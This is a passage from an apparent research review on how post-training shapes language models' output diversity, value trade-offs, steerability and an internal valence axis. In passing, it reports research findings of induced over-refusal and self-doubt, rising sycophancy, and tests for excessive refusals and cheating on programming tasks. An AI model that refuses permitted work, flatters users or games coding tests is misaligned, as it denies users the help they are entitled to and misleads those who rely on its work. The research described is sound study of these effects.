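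A model's representations can also become more varied while its answers become less varied. Li and colleagues found that SFT and DPO spread Tülu 3.1's activations over more directions, while in Olmo 3 the same two stages made answers more alike. The models and texts were different, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it is a reason not to infer a compressed representation from repetitive output.

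Measures of wording and meaning can also miss similarities between answers. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a workshop paper from 2026, found that the emotional arcs of stories and their types of opening became less varied during tuning, even when the training method was designed to preserve diversity. The paper attributes this to training amplifying subtle preferences in the reward. A model's values could narrow in the same way if its answers differed in topic and style but always favoured the same kind of consideration.

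### Fewer choices at each word

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured variety at the level of single tokens. Their branching factor is the exponential of the average entropy per token:

branching factor = exp(H / N),

where H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens. If a model always chooses between four equally likely tokens, the branching factor is 4. In Llama models, tuning typically reduced it by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer the fall could be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2.

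Yang and colleagues also compared stages of tuning on a story-writing task. In OLMo-2 7B, SFT reduced the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another set of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 during SFT, then to 2.17 with either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm often used for RLHF. RLHF can be tested in these models but not in Olmo 3, and most of their loss of variety also came during SFT. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected new comparisons on the model's own answers avoided part of the fall after SFT.

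Base models can produce similarly predictable text with a little help from a tuned model. Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, but whenever it gave no next word a high probability, the much smaller tuned Llama 3 8B supplied one. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped. The researchers suggest that tuning teaches a model to begin in a certain style, with words such as "Sure", and that the base model already contains predictable continuations for such openings.

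If so, part of the drop in variety comes from choosing one kind of document out of the many that the base model could write. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the tuned model made the choices exactly where the base model was undecided, and some of the drop may come from taking those decisions away from the base model. Still, the base model's weights never changed, so variety can drop a lot without the model losing any knowledge of other views.

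The branching factor tends to fall as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models. When the researchers replaced the beginning of a text with random tokens, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model continued. Predictability therefore depends on the preceding text as well as on tuning.

The measure also depends very little on whether a model's stance varies. Suppose a model begins a 100-token answer with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and that first token fully determines the rest. It takes each side half the time, but its branching factor is only exp(0.693/100), or about 1.007. Another model might always answer yes but choose between two equally likely synonyms at every word. Its branching factor is 2, though its position never changes.

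### Several views in one answer

A model's answers can vary less because each one covers more. Lake and colleagues studied this with 434 questions on which sources conflict, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. They sampled five answers per question from Llama 2 7B and its chat version. GPT-4 classified each answer as "yes", "no", "both" (presenting both perspectives) or "other".

The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its answers to the same question often differed. The chat model mostly answered "both" and was much more consistent across samples. The researchers describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, where views vary across samples, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer presents a range of views. Suppose a base model answers yes half the time and no the other half, and its tuned version always presents both sides. The variety of stances across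 samples falls to zero, but each reader now sees two views instead of one. Variety would also be zero if the tuned model always answered yes, so a measure of variety across samples can't distinguish the two cases.

The 2022 forum discussion contained a similar argument about confidence. If a model assigns a claim 80% probability, its developer may want it to answer "probably" every time rather than "yes" in 80% of samples and "no" in the rest. The answer never varies, but it gives the user more information about the uncertainty than a single "yes" would. The stock reply to "Are bugs real?" is similarly constant, but unhelpful.

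To check whether the chat model had dropped anything useful, Lake and colleagues used 50 open-ended questions from online forums and similar sources. GPT-4 rated how much of each base-model answer's content the chat model's answer covered. Base-model answers that contained material missing from the chat model's were usually also rated unhelpful. On the conflicting questions, the base model's answers averaged 37 words and the chat model's 412, so the chat model's answers had much more room to include several perspectives.

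*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) also contradicts a simple link between tuning and narrow values. It counted the distinct values in different models' outputs and found that, when no particular values were induced, instruction-tuned models expressed the most and base models the fewest. Longer answers might explain this result too, since a longer text has more room to mention honesty, fairness or freedom.

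Mentioning a view is different from holding it or giving it fair weight. A "both" answer might spend four paragraphs on one side and a sentence on the other, and the four-way classification would not capture the imbalance. "Both" is also not always the better answer, especially where the evidence clearly favours one side. Lake and colleagues tested only small models, relied on GPT-4's ratings, and caution that their results don't show that tuned models handle diverse viewpoints well in general. The results do show that answers can vary less across samples while each answer includes more views.

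*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that models tuned with RLHF or DPO don't capture the range of people's preferences, and that their answers will lack variety as a result. Even if this is right, we can't infer from a model's uniform outputs that it fails to represent diverse preferences, since the uniformity may have other causes, such as a house style or better arithmetic.

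### Different individuals or random noise

More variety doesn't always mean more viewpoints. Suppose 100 people have settled opinions on a question and split evenly between two answers. A model that answers at random could produce the same split without representing any settled opinion. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tried to separate these cases by comparing variation within simulated individuals with variation between them.

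In their first task, the models named the colour they most associated with each of 199 words. The researchers simulated 150 participants by giving the model different contexts, and each participant answered twice. They scored every word by averaging this quantity over the participants:

|difference within a participant − difference between participants| / √2.

The score is near 0 if everyone draws answers from the same distribution, because the two differences are then about equal. It is high when people are consistent but disagree with each other. Human participants averaged 15.82, and no model came close. The preference-tuned models scored about half a point lower than their counterparts, a statistically significant but tiny effect compared with the gap between models and people.

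In the second task, people and models answered questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method then estimated the probability that a population contained more than one concept of each item. Among people, this probability was .43 for animals and .69 for politicians. It was well below this for most models, and preference tuning lowered it by about .08. The models also showed no more disagreement about politicians than about animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may target political topics more heavily in tuning.

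Some models' answers varied considerably. In the similarity task, two randomly chosen people agreed about half the time, and those models' simulated participants agreed about as often or less. But clustering showed little sign of distinct groups among the simulated participants, so most of their disagreement was probably noise.

The study mostly compares models that already had instruction tuning with versions that also had preference tuning, so it suggests that preference tuning has a small narrowing effect of its own. In most pairs, the preferences came from AI models instead of people. All the models had 7 billion parameters. There were exceptions to the pattern, such as the Gemma pair in the colour task when the researchers varied the temperature. Colours and animals have little to do with moral values, and the politicians are the only items that people are likely to judge by their values.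 Murthy and colleagues describe the result as a loss of diversity in conceptual representations, but they measured only answers.

### Whether prompting recovers the missing views

If tuning only changes which answers a model gives by default, a suitable prompt should bring the others back. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Verbalized Sampling*, where asking for several answers with their probabilities restored about two thirds of the base model's diversity in creative writing. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found less recovery. It had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model labelled each story's genre, location, main character's name and five other features. The labels varied much less for instruction-tuned models than for base models under every prompting method in the study. With most methods, they also varied less for the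 larger tuned models than for the smaller ones.

The two results may differ because the studies used different tasks and measures. Both studies also concern creative writing, where variety in a character's name counts as much as variety in the moral of the story. A prompt could restore variety in the names but not in the morals, or the reverse.

Murthy and colleagues asked for different views more directly, by describing a person in the prompt. The descriptions gave a race, gender, age, home town and occupation, but they did not produce human-like diversity. Unrelated Wikipedia sentences and scrambled words increased measured diversity more than the descriptions did. So more diverse answers after a change of prompt don't prove that the model has adopted another person's outlook.

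Lake and colleagues tested prompting in the opposite direction, to see whether a base model could imitate its tuned version. They gave the base model examples of the tuned model's answers and a summary of the answer it was supposed to produce. On the open-ended questions, the word overlap between the tuned model's answer and the best of the base model's five attempts was .33, compared with .34 between two answers by the tuned model. On the conflicting questions, the overlaps were .31 and .36. The match is less impressive because the summaries contained much of the content, but the base model could evidently write in the tuned model's manner without any change to its weights.

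This supports the idea that tuning selects from what pretraining taught, as does the experiment in which a tuned model supplied the words the base model was uncertain about. But both experiments show only that the base model contains the tuned model's behaviour, not that the tuned model can still express everything the base model could. Testing that requires asking the tuned model to argue for positions it no longer takes by default and checking whether it represents them accurately. Dierking and colleagues call this ability in-context steerability and treat its loss as separate from the collapse of the default stance.

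## Whether training toward some values removes others

A model that always puts personal freedom before family duty may have lost the ability to side with family duty, or it may still be able to when asked. Dierking and colleagues designed an experiment to tell these cases apart. They use "default collapse" to mean a narrowing of the model's ordinary answers and "steerability loss" to mean a weaker response to instructions.

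### Six dimensions, one side at a time

The experiment used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and research students checked them. Each question offers two actions, one for each side of a cultural dimension described by the psychologist Geert Hofstede.

| Dimension | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Equal voice | Respect for hierarchy |
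| Individualism | Duty to the group | Personal choice |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility | Predictability |
| Achievement | Care and quality of life | Competition and success |
| Time orientation | Present commitments | Future benefits |
| Indulgence | Restraint | Enjoyment |

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each side, which made twelve copies. They did this with SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and with RLHF on Llama 3.1. One copy, for example, went through 226 questions three times, and the right answer was always the one that favoured personal choice. The researchers kept back all questions about work and family, and a third of the questions on other topics, for three tests:

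- In the default test, the model sees only the question and the two actions.
- In the steering test, the prompt also describes one side as a principle and tells the model to answer by it. The model passes a question only if it follows the instruction for both sides.
- In the recognition test, the prompt describes one side and asks which action expresses it. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

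The table gives average results for the twelve Llama copies after SFT. The last column shows the effect of a later round of training on recognition questions alone. The default starts at 50% because the researchers trained toward both sides of every dimension.

| Held-out questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
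| Model follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Model recognises both answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The effect of training extended to new topics and a new answer format. On work and family, which were absent from training, the models' default answer was on the trained side 99% of the time, and they followed both instructions on only about 1% of questions. The default also shifted when the models answered in their own words, though training had used only multiple-choice questions. A judge model gave the final Llama copies an average of 6.1 on a seven-point scale, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the trained side.

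### Default and steerability can come apart

The DPO runs show most clearly that default collapse and steerability loss are separate. In GPT-4.1 mini, the default collapsed almost completely at every training strength. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% at β = 0.5, which keeps the model fairly close to its starting point, but both fell below 25% at β = 20. Two models can therefore give the same one-sided answers when nobody asks for a perspective, yet differ greatly in their ability to take the other side.

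In the RLHF runs, the default depended more on β. The trained side was the default on 52% of questions at β = 5, 69% at β = 20, and between 86% and 96% at β = 50 and above. Steerability fell during training at every β, and it fell faster when β was larger.

Disagreement among annotators helped preserve the model's default only when they were almost evenly split. Dierking and colleagues simulated disagreement by reversing some of the preference labels. With a 75–25 split and β = 1,000, the majority's side became the default on 93% of questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With a 55–45 split, the figure was 70%. At 75–25, the reward model had learned to score the majority's answer higher on nearly every question, so the minority's votes had almost no effect on the training signal.

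When the RLHF models answered in their own words, longer training still made them less steerable, but stronger pressure (a larger β) didn't. The models trained with the weakest pressure were the least steerable, averaging 4.3 at β = 10 against 5.4 at β = 1,000, where 7 means that the model fully adopted the requested side. The multiple-choice results at low β are also less reliable, because at β = 10 the models gave the two answer letters only 13% of the next-token probability.

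### Erased or disused

A model that fails to take the other side may be unable to identify that side's answer, or may identify the answer and still not give it. Recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Dierking and colleagues conclude that refusal to follow the instruction explains only a small share of the failures.

The Llama copies may have failed many of the recognition questions because hundreds of similar questions had taught them to pick the trained action whenever they saw two options. A model that guessed separately for each side would pass 25% of the questions, and one that picked the same action whatever the prompt described would pass none. The copies passed only 11% and 0.9%, so they had largely stopped responding to the description. They could also have stopped responding to it because they no longer understood the opposing side.

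The Llama copies' written answers support the habit explanation, at least partly. Near the end of training, the copies followed both instructions on 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions. When the researchers removed the options and asked for the opposing side, they scored 4.9 out of 7, still leaning toward the requested side, compared with 6.3 before training. They had become worse at expressing the opposing side, but much less so than the multiple-choice test suggests.

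Recognition training provides stronger evidence that the ability survived. Dierking and colleagues trained the collapsed Llama copies to say which action expressed which side, without asking them to adopt a side. Steerability rose above 90% after a few updates, including on work and family, and the default mostly stayed where the first round of training had put it. The largest exception was the copy trained toward present commitments, whose default fell to 35%. Written answers also recovered. Such a quick recovery on topics outside the training set would be surprising if one-sided training had erased what the model knew about the opposing side.

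Recognition training can also teach a model something new, so the recovery doesn't prove that the model had the knowledge all along. The researchers repeated the experiment with political survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Before any training, the model could match both groups to their answers on only 13% of the questions. After one-sided training and then recognition training, it could do so on 64%. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% and then rose to 66%. Both scores ended higher than they started, so at least some of the improvement was new.

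The results on the political questions also weaken the case for a link between recognising a side and adopting it, because recognition rose from 13% to 33% during one-sided training while steerability fell. In the main experiment, the recognition and steering prompts had nearly the same wording, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that some of the recovery could be transfer between two similar tasks.

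Disuse still explains the cultural dimensions better than removal does, but this evidence comes only from the models' answers. A direct test would look for the opposing side of a dimension in a collapsed model's activations before any retraining. The nearest evidence is about valence. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports that the internal directions for good and bad states in OLMo-2 32B barely changed during SFT and DPO.

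### Why ordinary post-training is milder

Dierking and colleagues say their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models. In one-sided training, the right answer never depends on a perspective given in the prompt, so a model can ignore the perspective and still answer correctly. Ordinary post-training mixes many tasks and values, and includes many examples in which the model must do what the prompt asks. Most runs of the experiment also used unanimous labels, and each question had only two possible answers.

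Ordinary post-training can still narrow the range of values a model relies on by default. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) gave models situations in which two social roles make competing demands, and recorded which of Schwartz's values their reasoning relied on. In family situations, benevolence accounted for 37% of the base OLMo-2 model's choices, 64% after SFT and 83% in the final version. The base model already favored one value in situations about society, where it relied on universalism 84% of the time.

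Evidence on steerability is more mixed. Dierking and colleagues cite a finding by Sorensen and others that released instruction-tuned models are less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks. But in the Qwen value-conflict comparison, both the base and the tuned version favoured a value or its rival when prompted to. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) measured how well researchers could steer Olmo 3 7B through its activations. In the Instruct line, the score fell from 1.8 after SFT to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. In the Think line, it fell from 4.2 to 1.2 after DPO, then rose to 6.4 after reinforcement learning. These scores are weak evidence about prompting, because a model that is hard to steer through its activations could still follow instructions, but they suggest that steerability lost at one stage can return at a later one.

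### Effects on other values

Dierking and colleagues tested each copy only on the dimension it had trained on, so their results can't show whether training a model toward personal choice also changes how it evaluates hierarchy or risk. Effects on untrained dimensions matter most for determining whether values collapse onto fewer dimensions.

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* tested whether training a model toward one value affects the other values it expresses. The researchers labelled the values expressed in four existing preference datasets and made a separate training set for each of 15 values, including honesty, empathy, privacy and humour. They kept only the pairs in which one answer expressed the value and the other didn't, and always marked the one that did as preferred. They used DPO to train eight models on each set, then counted the values in the models' answers to 6,360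 prompts about political issues.

Training toward one value also increased the expression of related values and sometimes of contrasting ones, so expressing one value more doesn't have to mean expressing its rivals less. Training toward each of the 15 values also made the models more validating and sycophantic, which suggests that different training targets can share an effect. Imprecise labels may explain part of this. When people checked the training examples, they found the intended value in about 77% on average, but in only 38% of those for empathy. Counting mentions of values also can't show how a model would choose between two that conflict.

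### Which data set the default

In ordinary training, much of what a model values by default seems to come from instruction tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then preference tuning. At each checkpoint, they asked 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", on 11 contested topics. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

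The models quickly took on the stance of their SFT data. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, about 72% of the relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised Llama 3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first tenth of training. In Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Training the same model on Alpaca raised support by 15 points and barely changed neutrality. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them opinions. The neutrality in WildChat may partly come from OpenAI's tuning of GPT-3.5.

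Preference tuning on two common datasets changed models' positions less. In UltraFeedback, AI models rate the answers, while HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human comparisons. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in both usually took similar stances and differed mainly in length, tone or style. Training on such pairs does little to change a model's position.

A smaller change can still be noticeable, however. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much support changed after training on UltraFeedback. SimPO is a method similar to DPO, but it doesn't compare the model with its starting version.

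| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, but several are as large as the change in support that Alpaca produced on immigration.

To test whether the small contrast in stance was the reason, they generated 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. They trained some models to prefer the supportive answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. On immigration, DPO on supportive answers raised Llama 3B's support by 53 points, compared with 15 for SimPO and none for PPO. DPO on opposing answers moved the model only partway toward opposition, which did not become its main stance. DPO thus strengthened a stance that SFT had already made likely more readily than it reversed one.

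The effect of preference tuning therefore depends on both the gap in values within each pair and the algorithm. PPO barely changed the models' stances even with strongly contrasting pairs, which Bhatia and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty, because weakening it allowed larger changes. They measured only default stances, not whether the models could still argue for the positions they had moved away from.

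Google DeepMind researchers found a similar role for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in much larger models. They gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only the SFT stage, then compared them with the finished models. The two versions scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

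Preference tuning can change choices that its data hardly mention. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B to choose a sauce. The base model chose pesto 5% of the time, the SFT version 27% and the DPO version 67%, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. DPO also changed which brands the model picked. Yet a search of 260,000 comparisons for requests for product advice found only three preferred answers and one rejected answer that named the favoured brand first. The search could have missed indirect associations. The shift might also come from the tastes of the AI models that judged the answers. In Tülu 3, whose preference data came from a single judge, GPT-4o, DPO moved the choice of brand 8 points toward GPT-4o's. So a dataset may shift a model's preferences even if its pairs show no obvious difference in values.

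### How models weigh honesty against tact

Values can also change in relative weight without any of them disappearing. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied this with a model of polite speech from psychology. In a typical scenario, someone asks how their cake tasted, and the speaker privately gives it one star out of five. The language model picks the most likely reply from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The psychological model assumes that a speaker chooses a reply with probability proportional to exp(αU), where

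U = w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation.

Informativeness is how well the listener can work out the speaker's real opinion, and self-presentation is how well the reply conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The number α measures how consistently the speaker picks the best reply. The researchers could estimate the three weights from many choices.

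In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on either UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF, with either DPO or PPO, for eight combinations in total. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to a higher weight on informativeness and HH-RLHF to a higher weight on kindness. But Qwen's weight on informativeness was higher than Llama's for every pairing of dataset and algorithm, and the two models did not converge. The starting model seemed to matter more than the preference data or the algorithm.

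This doesn't show that pretraining fixed the weights. Murthy and colleagues call both starting models base models, but the models' developers had already instruction-tuned them, which may have caused some of the difference. The experiment also used only one pass through the preference data, and the reward model for PPO was trained partly on the same two datasets, so there was little opportunity for the algorithms to produce different results.

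The same study found that commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still easy to steer with prompts. When told to be informative or to make the listener feel good, they shifted the weight they gave each value in the expected direction, and by more than people did under similar instructions. When told to do both, they projected a more even balance between the two. At least for this trade-off, the models could still act on both values after ordinary post-training.

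### Predicting changes from the data

If training data determine which values a model favours, changes in those values should be predictable before training. Sun, Conmy and Engels tried this with Olmo 3 7B Instruct in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* They ranked 265 values by how strongly the model favoured each in its answers to 43,960 queries that set two values against each other. Safety-related values rose in the ranking during SFT and fell during DPO.

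One method predicts the effect of DPO without any training. It subtracts the activations for each rejected answer from those for the preferred one, then measures how far these differences point along a direction for each value. The predicted changes had a rank correlation of .741 with the actual ones.

Much of this success probably comes from detecting refusals. For many of the values, refusing was the clearest way to express them. A model can show respect for intellectual property, for instance, by declining to copy a book. When DPO made Olmo less likely to refuse, all of these values fell together. Sun and colleagues concluded that most of the change in values during DPO came from fewer refusals, and that their method was probably detecting this simpler change. Changes across a list of 265 values can therefore look like a broad moral shift when the model has mainly changed one habit. The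 same confound could make a model's values look low-dimensional, because any values it expresses by refusing will rise and fall together.

The researchers then made new queries designed to avoid refusals. Safety-related values still tended to move together, though less strongly, so refusal doesn't explain all of the overlap. The value directions also varied along a second dimension, from emotion to logic, that was independent of safety.

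A separate analysis of Olmo's preference data, described by Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), found a greater willingness to write stories about "fart fishing", a change nobody had thought to test for. Because the data are public, the analysts could trace the change to individual pairs of answers.

The difference between preferred and rejected answers isn't always enough to predict how training will change a model's values. When Sun and colleagues trained Olmo's SFT version on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the model became less safe, even though the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. Even the preferred answers were less safe than the model's own. They also reversed the labels on 16,000 of Olmo's own DPO pairs. The reversed labels favoured safety and changed the model's values more than the original labels did, probably because SFT had already pushed the model toward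 safety.

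## Whether reward training builds a good-bad axis or uses an existing one

A model could learn a good-bad axis from text and keep it almost unchanged through tuning, while reward training changes what the model places along it. On this intermediate view, the axis should already affect the behaviour of a model that has only been pretrained, and things with no emotional meaning should move along it once training rewards or punishes them.

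### A maze of neutral emoji

Ordinary reward training is a poor test of the second prediction, because people usually already think of the rewarded behaviour as good. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, avoided this problem by using a maze whose tiles showed one of three emoji with no obvious emotional charge: a triangular ruler, a card index or a receipt. Stepping on a ruler brought a reward, stepping on a card index a punishment, and stepping on a receipt a tiny penalty. The researchers call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but never showed the models those names. At each turn, the prompt gave the model's position and the emoji on the four neighbouring tiles, and the model answered with a compass direction.

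After training the model on the maze with reinforcement learning, the researchers recorded its activations as it chose the last move of each path. The reward vector is the average activation for moves onto Gold minus the average for moves onto Mold or Path. The punishment vector is the same contrast for Mold. As a control, they extracted both vectors from the model as it was before maze training.

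In the trained model, the reward and punishment vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, so they amount to one axis. The researchers then compared this axis with PC1 of a set of emotion vectors, which separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions. The reward vector fell on the pleasant side and the punishment vector on the unpleasant side, while the control vectors showed little of this pattern. In *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical assessment of such studies, Williams (2026) points out that the cosine between the axis and PC1 was only .12 (an angle of about 83 degrees). Random directions in a space with a few thousand dimensions typically have cosines of around .02, so the overlap is probably real, but PC1 accounts for less than 2% of the axis's squared length.

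Steering broadly affected tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding the punishment vector made the model describe its own state more negatively, refuse more requests, give a lower probability that its answers were correct, and interrupt sound reasoning with long loops of self-doubt. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Even without steering, the model's activations lay further toward the reward end when it answered mathematics and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence.

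The most important control swapped the emoji, so that the ruler brought punishment and the card index brought reward. The effects switched with the reward, which rules out the ruler emoji itself as the cause. They also appeared in other model families and sizes and with other reinforcement-learning algorithms. They largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so a numerical reward may not be necessary, and training that consistently favours one outcome over another may be enough.

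The researchers tested whether maze training had created the axis by using vectors from the trained model to steer the model from before maze training. In the earlier model, the axis did not respond to maze outcomes, but steering along it had the same effects on tone, confidence, backtracking and refusal. Maze training had therefore connected the tiles to a direction that already influenced the model's behaviour.

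The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already been tuned, so this transfer alone can't show that the direction came from pretraining. But the effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained, which is evidence that it did. Han and colleagues conclude that post-training uses an existing axis rather than creating one. They call it a functional welfare axis because it seems to track whether the model is succeeding or failing at what it is trying to do, and they don't claim that the model experiences anything.

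Reward training can enlarge an existing axis as well as use it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up by Abdullah and colleagues, who found that the axis already had a small but reliable share of the activations that the model can put into words, and that reinforcement learning increased that share. Jhaveri and colleagues also caution that naturally arising states have weaker effects than states produced by steering, so an axis can have much less influence in ordinary use than in a steering experiment.

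### The choice of contrast

In an online discussion of the maze study, a reader asked why the contrasts included moves onto Path, and how this affected the finding that the two vectors are nearly opposite. Let g, m and p be the average activations for moves onto Gold, Mold and Path. Without Path, the reward vector would be g − m and the punishment vector m − g. These are exact opposites whatever the model represents. With Path in the pool and equal weights, the vectors become

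reward = g − (m + p)/2 and punishment = m − (g + p)/2.

The two vectors don't have to be opposites, but the formula biases their cosine toward negative values. If the three averages were equally far from each other, with no axis running through them, the cosine would be −0.5, so only a value well below that is evidence of an axis.

Han replied that the Path average lies somewhere between the other two, although the three form more of a triangle than a straight line. The vectors also remained nearly opposite when the researchers measured both from Path alone, as g − p and m − p, so the pooling doesn't explain the result. Measuring from Path alone is a much harder test, because the cosine would be +.5 if the three averages were equally far apart.

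The reader also asked whether the trained model regards itself as seeking Gold. Han had designed some questions to find out, but the results were unclear. Han thinks the model doesn't like the rewarded emoji outside the maze. If so, training attached an outcome in a particular game to the axis rather than making the emoji itself generally good. Finally, the reader asked whether the axis tracks the total reward collected along a path or only how the path ends, which the paper had not tested.

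### Doing well and feeling good

An axis that tracks success at a task may differ from the one that separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, or kind from cruel acts. Williams examines whether the functional welfare axis plays the role that pleasantness and unpleasantness play in people and animals. The axis shares some basic features with valence, since it has positive and negative ends, varies by degree, and changes as events unfold. But a belief about how a task is going would also have these features, and so might a desire or a model's representation of a character it is playing.

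Williams argues that valence should also motivate a system to continue or repeat what feels good and to stop or avoid what feels bad. Increases in negative language, self-doubt and refusal don't fit this pattern well. Progress toward a goal can also occur without pleasure. People often become anxious as they get close to something they want, and a calm chess player can follow the state of a game without feeling particularly good or bad.

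Han and colleagues compare their axis to the "common currency" that some neuroscientists think the brain uses to compare unlike options, such as resting and looking for food. Such a currency would be close to an evaluative core, because it would put many kinds of things on one scale. Williams accepts that the axis appears in several kinds of task, but finds no evidence that the model gives each option a value on it and then compares those values. Han and colleagues extracted the axis from moves that led directly to an outcome, and in the mathematics tasks they measured it just after telling the model whether it was right. Backtracking might reflect a comparison between persisting and trying something else, but this is untested.

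It is also unclear why reinforcement learning would use such an axis. Williams notes that the training algorithm calculates the reward outside the model and changes the weights directly, so the model doesn't need to represent the reward to learn from it. One possible answer is that models learn from text how characters respond to success and failure, and training draws on that knowledge. *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a set of slides, similarly attributes another group of evaluative representations in language models more to the modelling of personas than to reinforcement learning.

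### How tuning raises the value of a word

Qwen3-8B has a direction that tracks whether the model's current approach is likely to succeed. It resembles the functional welfare axis but was built without training. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey used 300 synthetic conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives only +1 or −1 as feedback. They took the first paragraph after the player had discovered the rule and computed the axis as the average activation after the point where the text satisfied the rule minus the average before it. At the best layers, the axis separated the two parts of new paragraphs with an AUC above .95, even for rules not used to build it.

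Correct programs also generally scored higher on the axis than versions with bugs, scrambled lines or meaningless variable names. When the researchers steered the model toward high value, it wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, while steering toward low value made it add rambling explanations.

They then used DPO to attach value to arbitrary words. Each of 50 copies of the model learned to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from short lists of unrelated items. The preferred word had the highest value in its list 21% of the time before training, which is close to chance, and 36.2% of the time afterwards. The change carried over to ordinary sentences, where the value of the preferred word rose roughly 25 times as much as that of control words. In programming tasks, the trained copies wrote fewer comments and shorter programs when the researchers told them to use their preferred word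 in the names of functions and variables. Copies trained to avoid a word did the opposite when they had to use it.

This fits the second prediction of the intermediate view, since "grapefruit" had no special connection to success before training. However, the preferred word did not come first in almost two thirds of the lists. The increase occurred only when the word appeared in the model's own answer, and raising a word's value in the user's prompt did not make the model choose it more often. The axis therefore seems to reflect the model's confidence after it has done what training favoured, more than how attractive an option is to it beforehand.

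Supervised training had a similar effect. After fine-tuning on a set of mathematics problems or science questions, the model assigned higher value to correct answers to new questions of the same kind, but not to answers from a different mathematics test. So preference tuning isn't the only kind of training that can raise value, and the rise may partly reflect greater familiarity with a type of answer.

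Post-training as a whole also seems to have linked the axis to political sensitivity. In the post-trained model, some of the lowest-scoring user prompts were questions about whether Taiwan is part of China, a pattern the base model lacked. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the axis itself comes from pretraining or post-training. The word experiment shows that tuning can use the axis, but all of their DPO runs started from a model that had already been post-trained.

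### When valence begins to guide choices

Comparing checkpoints shows more clearly what each training stage contributes. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser built a valence direction from short first-person passages about states such as contentment, serenity, frustration and dread. They then tested whether a model's choices depended on that direction when the input text stayed the same.

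The model first wrote six passages about its experience in each of two imaginary zones with meaningless names. A language model stores intermediate results for the text so far and reuses them when it writes the next word. The researchers recalculated these results for the finished text, steering along the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The words were identical in every condition, so any change in the choice had to come from the stored results.

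In five of seven tuned models, more positive steering reliably made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects. Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on checkpoints of OLMo-2 32B. The effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after instruction tuning. It emerged mainly during DPO, although the valence direction barely changed between these stages.

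This is the clearest support for the intermediate view. The model already represented valence after pretraining, and preference tuning made its choices depend on that representation. A base model might fail the test because it follows instructions poorly, but that is less likely to explain the instruction-tuned version's failure. The stage-by-stage result comes from a single line of models, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B showed no robust effect even though both had been tuned, so preference tuning may not always create the link.

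The direction seems to represent how good or bad a zone would be for anyone, rather than a record of the model's own feelings. In the experiment, the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit to the zones, and steering equally changed the model's predictions of what a third person would choose.

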